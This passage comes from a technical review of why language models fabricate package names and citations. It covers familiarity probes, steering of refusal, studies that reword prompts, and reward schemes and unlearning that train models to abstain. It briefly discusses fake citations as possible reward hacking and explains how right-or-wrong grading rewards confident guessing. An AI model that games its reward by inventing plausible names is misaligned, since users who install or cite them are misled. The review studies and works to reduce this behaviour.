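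It did so clearly only in models with extensive training on Polish text. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 for the Bielik and PLLuM families, and at most 0.11 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Size mattered less. Qwen3's correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.11 between its 1.7B and 14B versions, while the smallest Bielik model reached 0.35. The best evidence comes from two PLLuM models that their developers built by further training existing models on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for the one based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 for the one based on Mistral NeMo 12B. The signal therefore seems to depend on how much relevant text a model has seen.

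Bielik 11B's accuracy rose with a name's popularity, from 6% for the least viewed names to 68% for the most viewed. Qwen3 14B was right only 16% of the time even on the most viewed names, although its probe separated real from fabricated names with an AUC of 0.86.

The probes reached 0.86 to 0.93 on that comparison in the largest model of each family. However, a classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so what looks like familiarity may partly be a response to plausible letter patterns. A probe on package names would have the same problem. It might flag `pyeawr` because of its odd spelling but miss `tide-reader`, which combines two ordinary words.

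The studies also show that a model can have a recognition signal without using it. Of the four largest models, Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B gave 1,600 answers each and never refused. Gemma 4 12B refused in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about fabricated ones. Among real names, it refused in more than half of its answers about people but only 3% of those about cities.

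Brzezinka controlled refusal in Gemma 4 12B by steering along a single familiarity direction. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and fabricated athletes from 73% to zero, and the model invented fluent biographies instead. Steering by the same amount in random directions produced garbled text and no refusals. These figures may overstate the effect, because Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes used to test it.

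### When the model writes the name itself

These experiments all measure how a model responds to a name in the prompt. A request for a package usually doesn't name one, but it contains familiar words, such as "Python", which might be enough to suppress a refusal.

The timing is also different when the model writes the name itself. Ferrando and colleagues read their features on the last token of a name, when the model has the whole name to work with. A model writing a name produces that token only as it completes the name, so a signal of unfamiliarity there would come too late to keep the name out of the answer, unless the model first drafts the answer in hidden reasoning. The signal could still lead to a correction in the next sentence.

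The signal could come earlier if the model represents a name before starting to write it. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the poems they examined, Haiku activated features for a possible rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before writing the line that would end with it. But choosing the last word in advance helps the model rhyme, and choosing a name in advance may not help it answer a request for a package.

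The closest test with packages comes from *We Have a Package for You!*. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether real and false names from the models' own answers were valid Python packages, then repeated the test with names that other models had produced. The table shows recall, which appears to be averaged over real and false names.

| Model | Recall on its own names | Recall on other models' names |
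|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama | 0.60 | 0.66 |

GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek identified their own false names with more than 75% accuracy. CodeLlama called most names valid, whether they were or not. The first three models could therefore often reject a false name they had written earlier, so a lack of knowledge does not always explain why they wrote it.

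In the table, every model did about as well on other models' names as on its own. This gives little support to Spracklen and colleagues' suggestion that models implicitly understand their own patterns of error. A general memory for package names, or a sense of which spellings look plausible, would explain the results more simply.

An accuracy of 89% is also less useful than it sounds. OpenAI's models had an average fabrication rate of 5.2% in that study, so 1,000 package mentions would include about 52 false names. If GPT-4 Turbo were 89% accurate on both real and false names, it would reject about 46 of the false ones and 104 of the real ones, so more than two-thirds of the names it rejected would be real.

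### Probes on generated names and citations

Other researchers have trained probes on names that models generated. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one that gives every token a score as the model writes it. If hᵢ is the list of internal numbers for token i, the score is:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The score for a whole name is the highest score among its tokens. This suits errors that appear late, such as a false date where only the last digits are wrong.

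To train the probe, the researchers collected long answers to factual questions, including requests for citations and legal cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the simple probe caught 65% of unsupported ones and the modified version caught 72%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

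The labels contain errors. In a test with deliberately altered text, the labelling system found 81% of the false details and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged ones. The researchers also counted a name as unsupported if the search found too little information about it. An obscure real name could therefore get the same label as a fabricated one, which would make a probe that detects obscurity seem better at detecting fabrication than it is.

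Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by others, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The researchers had the model the probe was trained on read the other model's text. As in the package test, it seems to be enough for a model to read a name, even if it didn't write it.

Two studies focus on citations. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate probe for each field of a reference, such as the title or the authors, using citations from Qwen2.5 32B. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined 4,587 citations that Tülu 3 8B, a smaller open model, wrote in answer to questions about law, medicine and science.

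| Study | What the probe learned from | What it was tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | Names, dates and citations | The same mixture, in new answers | 0.87 |
| Chen and colleagues | One field of a citation | The same field, on new topics | 0.81–0.92 |
| Chen and colleagues | One field of a citation | A different field | 0.46–0.59 |
| Naboulsi | True and false general statements | Citations | 0.43 |
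| Naboulsi | Citations | Citations from new questions | 0.89 |

The probes worked on the kind of item they were trained on and failed on others. Naboulsi's general truth probe had an AUC of 0.95 on ordinary statements, but on citations it did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. That conclusion may be too strong, because Obeso and colleagues trained one probe that worked on names, dates and citations together. Training a probe only on titles does not favour a direction that also works for authors, even if one exists. Anyone who wants to detect false package names should therefore train the probe on package names.

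High probe scores on citations do not necessarily mean that the model recognises a reference as false. Chen and colleagues ran finished references back through the model with a tag around each field, so their probes measured how it reads a citation, not how it chooses one. Their probe for the year worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done little processing. That probe may simply have learned that fabrication is more common with some years than others, since models fabricate more often when they cite recent papers.

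They also found small groups of neurons whose activity predicted errors in particular fields of a reference, such as the title. Quadrupling the activity of the title group cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, but accuracy in the other fields collapsed too, which looks more like general damage to the model than a specific effect on titles. Turning the group off raised title accuracy to 82.8%. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so this gain amounts to six or seven more correct titles.

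Naboulsi took the readings from citations in their original context, which is closer to observing the model as it writes. A probe for question difficulty reached only 0.52, so difficulty does not seem to explain the 0.89, although the measure of difficulty was crude. Naboulsi warns that the result does not show the model knows a citation is fake. Another language model labelled the citations, and in a hand-checked sample about a fifth of those it had labelled fabricated were not. If most of those mistakes involved obscure papers, this probe too may partly detect obscurity.

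None of these studies reports separate results for recurring false names, which could be the hardest to detect. A detector that missed only the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented would catch 95% of the distinct false names but just 58% of the total mentions. Many of those 104 names closely resemble the names of registered packages, so they may also seem more familiar to a model than one-off inventions do.

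## Telling the causes apart

The causes described so far bear on two different questions. Association and narrowed training help explain why a model writes one false name rather than another. Failed recognition helps explain why it gives a name at all instead of abstaining. Limited memory also matters for abstention, because it leaves the model unable to separate some false names from real ones. The probability of a false name depends on both parts:

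P(false name) = P(model gives a name) × P(that false name | model gives a name)

Suppose a model gives a name in 90% of its responses to a request for a tide-table package, and 60% of those names are the fabricated `tide-reader`. The false name then appears in 54% of all responses. Halving either probability would cut this to 27%. However, a model that gives a name half as often will also give fewer real names, whereas one that picks `tide-reader` half as often will give other names instead, some of which may be false too. An investigator therefore needs to count responses that give no name separately from the names themselves.

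This division resembles activation-monitoring theory, in which a related word comes to mind and the person then fails to notice that it was not on the list. But people check a word after it comes to mind, whereas the refusal mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced responds to a name in the question, before the model has written its answer. The recognition features in language models also differ from the human check in that they respond to whether a name is familiar, not to where it came from.

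### Errors made despite knowing the facts

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because it has the fact but fails to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, separated these cases with 2,925 questions about scientists. They paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles and had Google's Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, one description fits both Edward Witten and Albert Einstein until it states that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model being tested had to choose between the two names without searching the web.

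In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both questions correctly has the facts it needs to choose Witten. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong scientist and how many of the deciding facts it knew in those cases.

| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong choices | Errors with both facts known | Errors with one known | Errors with neither known |
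|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 38.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 36.3% | 58.8% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2% | 55.1% | 43.0% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 80.4% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 39.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 53.0% | 44.3% | 2.7% |

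In between 36% and 80% of the errors, the model answered both questions about the underlying facts correctly, and in at most 5.5% it answered neither correctly. The "neither" figures understate how many errors come from missing knowledge, because the correct answer is always "yes" for one scientist and "no" for the other. A model that lacks both facts and answers "no" both times gets exactly one right, so most errors from missing knowledge will appear in the "one known" column.

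The figures for "both" are more reliable. A model that guesses the two answers independently is as likely to get both wrong as both right, even if it favours "yes". Few errors came with both answers wrong, so blind guessing can explain only a few of the errors that came with both right. Informed guesses, such as assuming that a famous physicist has a Nobel Prize, could explain more.

Knowing the facts still helped. GPT-5.2 at its high setting chose wrongly on 6.3% of the questions where it knew both facts and on 37.2% of the rest. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings made no errors and the worst chose wrongly on 3.4% of the questions. The models could compare the scientists when given the facts, but sometimes failed when they also had to recall them.

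A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The researchers measured fame by the length, page views and external links of a scientist's Wikipedia page. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. For Claude at its low setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. Hu and colleagues infer that the errors come from specific associations, such as the link between a scientist and an award. They could not count those associations because the models' training data is private.

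The fame result may also combine two opposite effects. A model probably knows more about a famous scientist, including the fact that rules that person out. In every setting, missing that fact led to more errors than missing the fact about the correct scientist (46% against 32% for GPT-5.2 at its high setting). This extra knowledge could hide a pull towards famous names. Such a pull might matter more when a model has to supply the name itself, as in GPT-4o's false citations of the Adam paper.

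All eight settings got the same ten questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of even one such question would be about 1 in 60,000. Shared associations could explain the agreement, but so could mistakes in the answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Each question also has only two options, so any models that get it wrong must give the same wrong name. So although the study is good evidence that models can fail to use what they know, it is weak evidence about why separate models invent the same name. Hu and colleagues note that it does not cover open-ended fabrication or failures to abstain.

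### Errors that survive every rewording

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested for missing knowledge by asking the same question in many ways. They gave short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model answered wrongly, they tried up to 30 paraphrases of the question, three instructions and five combinations of temperature and other sampling settings. None of these changes added information. A second version included a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

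| Outcome across all the variations | Without the "I don't know" instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, never expressed uncertainty | 36% | 4% |
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, expressed uncertainty at least once | 2% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues treat an error as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at least once, reasoning that it must have had access to the knowledge. This is a generous standard. For half of the recoverable questions, Llama answered correctly on no more than 13% of paraphrases, and Gemma on no more than 17%. With ten paraphrases, three instructions and five settings, a model could make 150 attempts at each question. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 1% chance of guessing right each time would succeed at least once on 78% of questions. The real attempts are not independent, so luck matters less than this, but some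 of the 62% may still be lucky guesses.

The "I don't know" instruction moved most of the always-wrong answers into the uncertain group. This suggests that the models could express doubt about many of these questions, but the other instructions, which asked only for a short answer, discouraged it. But a single "I don't know" was enough to move an answer into the uncertain group, so the result does not show that the models would usually abstain.

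The two kinds of error also responded differently to attempts to fix them. Published methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and only 4% of the always-wrong ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the always-wrong errors. When a model fabricates an identifier, it is therefore worth rewording the request before assuming that the model lacks the right answer. This test is harder to apply to packages than to trivia, because a request may have several suitable packages or none.

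### Two opposite meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues call the always-wrong errors "confabulations", but other papers use the word for answers that vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answered KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues would class that error as recoverable. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the word's meaning varies even within one researcher's work. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the word for answers that contradict each other across samples.

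Neither definition covers whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. A model that is always wrong may give a different wrong answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. The table treats always being wrong and repeating the same answer as separate properties.

| | Right answer never appears | Right answer sometimes appears |
|---|---|---|
| The same false answer keeps returning | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues if reruns of one prompt give both answers, as with sotorasib; for neither group if the right answer appears only after rewording |
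| The false answers vary | Confabulation for both groups | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues |

Recurring false identifiers belong in the top row. If the same false name returns in nearly every run, a detector that looks for disagreement between samples, such as semantic entropy, has little to detect. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, but they warn that it does not help with consistent errors. On Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, it reached only 0.53, barely better than guessing. The tests used different models and question formats, but one would expect such a drop if associations produce the same wrong answer each time.

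### A procedure for one recurring name

The investigator should first confirm that the name is false and check when any package with that name first appeared. *Importing Phantoms* also counts a package as hallucinated if someone registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model could not have learned about it. If the cutoff is unknown, the paper counts packages first registered less than 90 days before the model's release.

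The table gives each cause's prediction at six further steps. "Tested" means a study has checked the prediction on some kind of name or string, though often not on a recurring identifier. "Inferred" means the prediction follows from the account but has not been tested directly. More than one column can apply to the same name, since association may supply it while failed recognition lets it through.

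| Step | Association with the request | Default name from training | Limited memory | Failed recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the prompt | Returns often if the false link is much stronger than the right one (inferred) | Returns often, even at temperature 1 (tested) | Comes from a stable pool of false names (inferred) | The model keeps answering, but the name may vary (inferred) |
| Reword the prompt | Returns while the trigger words remain (tested) | Returns even when the subject changes (tested) | Does not depend on particular words (inferred) | The model answers while the prompt contains a familiar name (tested) |
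| Try other models | Returns in models trained on similar text (inferred) | Differs between model families (tested), unless one trained on another's text (tested) | Almost never returns (inferred) | Other models also answer, but with different names (inferred) |
| Ask whether the name exists | The model may reject it once the trigger words are gone (inferred) | The model may accept it as familiar (inferred) | The model accepts it as readily as a real name (tested) | The model accepts it if the name itself seems familiar (inferred) |
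| Search the training text | The name or its parts appear in documents with the trigger words (tested) | The whole name appears in post-training text (tested) | The name need not appear (inferred) | The subject is common but the right answer is rare (inferred) |
| Read or steer the recognition signal | Reads as unfamiliar if the combination is new (inferred) | Reads as familiar (inferred) | Reads like a real name (inferred) | Steering towards "unfamiliar" makes the model decline (tested) |

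**Rerunning the prompt** 20 times at the temperature that users get will distinguish a persistent name from a rare one. If the name appears in 18 runs, its true rate is probably between 70% and 97%. A name with a 5% rate will be missed in all 20 runs about a third of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that a false association much stronger than the right one should produce a confident, repeated error, while two associations of similar strength should leave the outcome to chance. They give examples of both but did not test whether this predicts what happens when prompts are rerun.

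About ten paraphrases of the prompt are a reasonable start, because Kim and colleagues' labels changed little beyond that number. The investigator can then remove the suspected trigger words while keeping the rest of the prompt, and keep those words while changing the rest. In Sun and colleagues' tests, false outputs still returned more than 20% of the time when only a quarter of the prompt was kept and random words filled the rest. An unrelated request is a useful control, because a default name may appear there too.

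Turning on a model's reasoning can help distinguish missing knowledge from poor recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* first tested whether models could complete a fact in its original Wikipedia context, then asked about it in other ways. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, compared with 5–20% of those they had apparently not stored. If reasoning replaces a false name with the right one, the model probably had the knowledge already. Reasoning does not always help, however. Gemini made slightly more errors on the scientist questions at its high reasoning setting.

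An investigator can check whether other models produce the same false name. If models from several companies produce it, as they did the 104 names in Churilov's study, the explanation must cover all of them. Finding the name in only one model is less informative, because most false names are rare. The investigator should also give the other models the reworded prompts, because words in the original request may have led them all to the same name.

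**Asking the model whether the name exists** requires a new conversation, so that the earlier answer cannot influence the reply. The investigator should mix the false name with obscure real ones, since a model that rejects every unfamiliar name has not identified the false one. Asking the model to use the package is a different test, in which it can reject the false name and still write another. Raj and Sahu gave a coding model ten requests that named fabricated packages. It proposed the requested name once, substituted real packages in six cases, and in the other three suggested a similar name that Raj and Sahu also classed as suspect, such as `fastvector` for `fastvectorai`.

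A model that rejects the name when asked about it may not have been able to reject it while writing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found a similar gap with questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia stated a fact. Most models were worse at producing the answers than they were for questions in the original order, but no worse at choosing them from four options. The paper compares this to people who cannot recall an answer but expect to recognise it.

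If a model's training data is public, an investigator can search it for the whole name, then for parts of the name alongside words from the request. Sun and colleagues compared OLMo-7B's false outputs with its training data of about 400 million documents. The more strongly a trigger was linked to a false output in that data, the more often the trigger tended to reproduce it (correlation 0.72). For closed models, web pages published before the model's knowledge cutoff are an imperfect substitute. Later pages are poor evidence because their writers may have copied the name from a model.

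**Reading or steering the familiarity signal.** This requires access to the model's internal activity, but may be worthwhile for errors that survive rewording. Kim and colleagues found that methods using internal activity detected consistently wrong answers better than those using expressed or sampled uncertainty. Steering alone is a weak test of the cause, because a strong push towards "unfamiliar" can make a model refuse to answer even about famous people. Reading the signal without steering it is more informative. The investigator can compare the false name with real names of similar spelling and obscurity, both just before the model writes the name and on its last token. If the false name looks as familiar as the real ones, recognition has failed. If it looks less familiar, the model has a usable signal that did not stop the answer, perhaps because it came too late.

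## Training a model to abstain

A model can have a usable signal that a name is unfamiliar and still write the name, because most training and testing penalizes a wrong name no more than a missing one. Teaching a model to abstain therefore starts with how developers score its answers.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

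expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, then answering scores better on average than abstaining when the probability p of being correct is greater than L / (1 + L). Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets L to 0, so any guess with a chance of being correct is worth making. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t can set the penalty to L = t / (1 − t).

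For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points and the expected score becomes 4p − 3. A model that assigns a package name an 80% probability of being correct gains 0.2 points on average by writing it, but at 60% it loses 0.6 points on average.

| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
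| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question so that the model can adjust to them. Anyone who copies the wording from the 2025 preprint will get a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which would put the threshold at 67%. The later version in Nature uses 3.

They also prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading when a correct answer exists. When none exists, as when a user asks for a package that nobody has written, a guess and an abstention both score zero, so abstaining still gains nothing.

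The scoring rule determines which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −56 per 100 questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to guess, its correct answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong ones to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

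Stating the penalty in the prompt is not enough. Kalai and colleagues tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than a program would score by replying "I don't know" to everything.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Early work taught models to abstain by training them on examples. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a set of training questions once and compared its answers with the key. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. They measured average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident about are correct. For a model with 13 billion weights, average precision on a multiple-choice exam rose from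 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning to 68.9 with their method. But for the 7-billion version, it fell from 78.1 to 74.6 on a set of factual questions about subjects outside the training.

This method still trains the model on correct answers to questions it had failed, which carries its own risk. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured that risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and factual questions built from Wikidata. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, and fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts.

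The model learned the unknown facts slowly. When the researchers stopped training after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them and they did little harm. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and it made more mistakes on other questions. A linear formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of all training examples that are known facts the model has learned in fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

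The model also got worse at kinds of question that were not in the training. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could make it worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers that its existing knowledge did not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews research suggesting that newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts, which may help explain why the same fabrications recur.

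These results suggest that trying to stop a model from making up package names by fine-tuning it on a long list of obscure real ones could backfire. However, Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short factual questions.

Relabelling worked better. The researchers took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The table converts their published figures into shares of all test questions.

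| Training label for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The relabelled model gave about 7 points fewer correct answers and about 35 points fewer wrong ones. Further training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered, which stayed at 61.8%. That is a large improvement but still below 75%, so with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, this model would score lower than one that never answers.

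Relabelling might carry over to new questions partly because a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions much as it learned to in training, according to earlier research that Gekhman and colleagues cite. If it learned to answer such questions confidently, it answers new ones confidently too.

The choice of known examples also affects accuracy. Fine-tuning only on facts the model always got right led to 40.5% accuracy, while fine-tuning on facts it got right some of the time led to 43.6%. A training set for package names should therefore include names the model recalls unreliably, as well as famous ones such as `numpy` and ones it has to decline.

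### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can apply the scoring rule directly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the rule above with L = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

*TruthRL* trains with GRPO, the same method Atmakuru and Goyal used in their experiment. The table shows each reward minus the average reward for a group of eight answers to one question, before GRPO's final rescaling. If the number is positive, training makes that kind of answer more likely.

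| Group of eight answers | Average reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 1 "I don't know", 1 wrong | 0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −1.625 |
| 1 right, 1 "I don't know", 6 wrong | −0.625 | +1.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| 1 "I don't know", 7 wrong | −0.875 | – | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 8 "I don't know" | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The same reward discourages the model from abstaining on questions it usually gets right and encourages it to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong. With right-or-wrong rewards, every answer in the third group would score zero, so the model would learn nothing from that group. *TruthRL* reports that, during training, abstention rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 19.1% reduction in hallucination from three-way rewards.

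*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-way reward, like the one in the last row of the table, can make a model collapse into abstaining. Consider a model that is right 40% of the time but cannot yet tell which questions it will get right. Each answer earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average and each abstention earns 0, so the model learns to abstain on everything. Once all eight answers in a group are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model towards answering. *KARL* proposes a reward that takes account of what the model knows. A simpler adjustment is to change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward could cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

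A faulty grader can accidentally set the wrong threshold for abstaining. When Brzezinka used a language model to judge answers about Polish names, the judge marked about 88% of Gemma 4 12B's explicit refusals as factually correct. If a developer used that judge's verdicts as rewards, a refusal would receive an average reward of 0.88, and the model would get more reward by refusing whenever it was less than 88% likely to be right.

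### Rewarding honest confidence

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains the model to use one confidence threshold for deciding whether to answer, but it should be more certain when giving an install command than when brainstorming. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing a single threshold by having the model state its confidence with each answer and averaging the reward over all thresholds.

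The derivation is short. Multiply the earlier scores by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t and an abstention still earns 0. Treat the model as answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at every threshold above it. Adding up the rewards for thresholds from 0 to q gives q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling both and combining them gives:

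reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 by stating 60%, but only 0.24 by stating 95%.

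In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with a correctness reward plus a Brier score and report that accuracy and calibration both improved. They also warn that rewards based only on whether an answer is right often worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers in subjects the models weren't trained on.

After such training, a developer can choose a confidence threshold for each use and withhold any answer whose confidence falls below it. A model that recommends the false name `tide-reader` with 95% confidence loses 0.90 points every time. But this works only if the grader identifies `tide-reader` as nonexistent. The model also has to state a confidence for each name, because a single figure for a whole program would hide one doubtful package among ten safe ones.

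### Training on package names

The studies of abstention mostly used general questions. The main experiments on identifiers have tried to replace false names with real ones instead of teaching the model to leave out the false ones.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues removed the false package names from their models' answers and fine-tuned two small models on the 560,000 valid responses that remained. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's share of false names fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. The training examples paired code or requests with lists of packages, so the model may have become better at listing packages at the expense of writing programs. CodeLlama 7B lost less programming ability, but its share of false names also fell less.

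The researchers also tried two remedies that don't change the model's weights. Adding descriptions of relevant real packages to the prompt cut DeepSeek's share of false package names to 12.24%. Having the model check its own names and try again cut DeepSeek's share to 13.04%, but barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify every name as valid.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a more selective method called adaptive unlearning. The model first writes several programs for each training prompt and lists the packages they need. Software looks up every name in a saved copy of the PyPI registry and sorts the tokens of the answer into real package names, false package names and everything else. Each group then has its own term in the training loss:

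loss = 1.00 × CE(real names) + 1.25 × NPO(false names) + 1.00 × CE(other tokens)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss, which makes the tokens more probable. NPO, or negative preference optimization, makes them less probable:

NPO = −log σ(−β × log[π(name) / π₀(name)])

Here π is the name's current probability, π₀ is its probability under the original model, β controls the strength of the push, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The push weakens as the false name becomes rarer. With β = 1, a name at a hundredth of its original probability gets about a fiftieth of the initial push. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the false names, doesn't weaken in this way and can damage other abilities.

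The loss term for other tokens was essential. When the researchers removed it, the model became much worse at coding and sometimes generated text indefinitely.

The model trains on each batch of answers for many passes before writing new ones. With one pass per batch, 13.8% of names were still false at the end, compared with 4.0% with 14. When a prompt stops producing false names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and training continues. The share of false names was 10.7% with no rewordings, 3.9% with six per prompt, and 6.3% with ten.

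The coding scores in the table are HumanEval scores for the first two rows and averages of four tests for the others, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Method and model | False names before | After | Coding score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on valid packages, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 51.4 | 25.3 |
| Fine-tuning on valid packages, CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 19.6 | 16.4 |
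| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek 7B | 21.23% | 2.56% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Gradient ascent, DeepSeek 7B | 21.23% | 7.20% | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Adaptive unlearning, DeepSeek 16B | 27.75% | 6.13% | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Gradient ascent, DeepSeek 16B | 27.75% | 13.75% | 77.4 | 77.4 |

Adaptive unlearning removed the most false names from both DeepSeek models. Gradient ascent removed about two-thirds of them from the 7B model and half from the 16B model, with almost no change in coding ability. A developer who cares most about coding might therefore prefer gradient ascent for the larger model.

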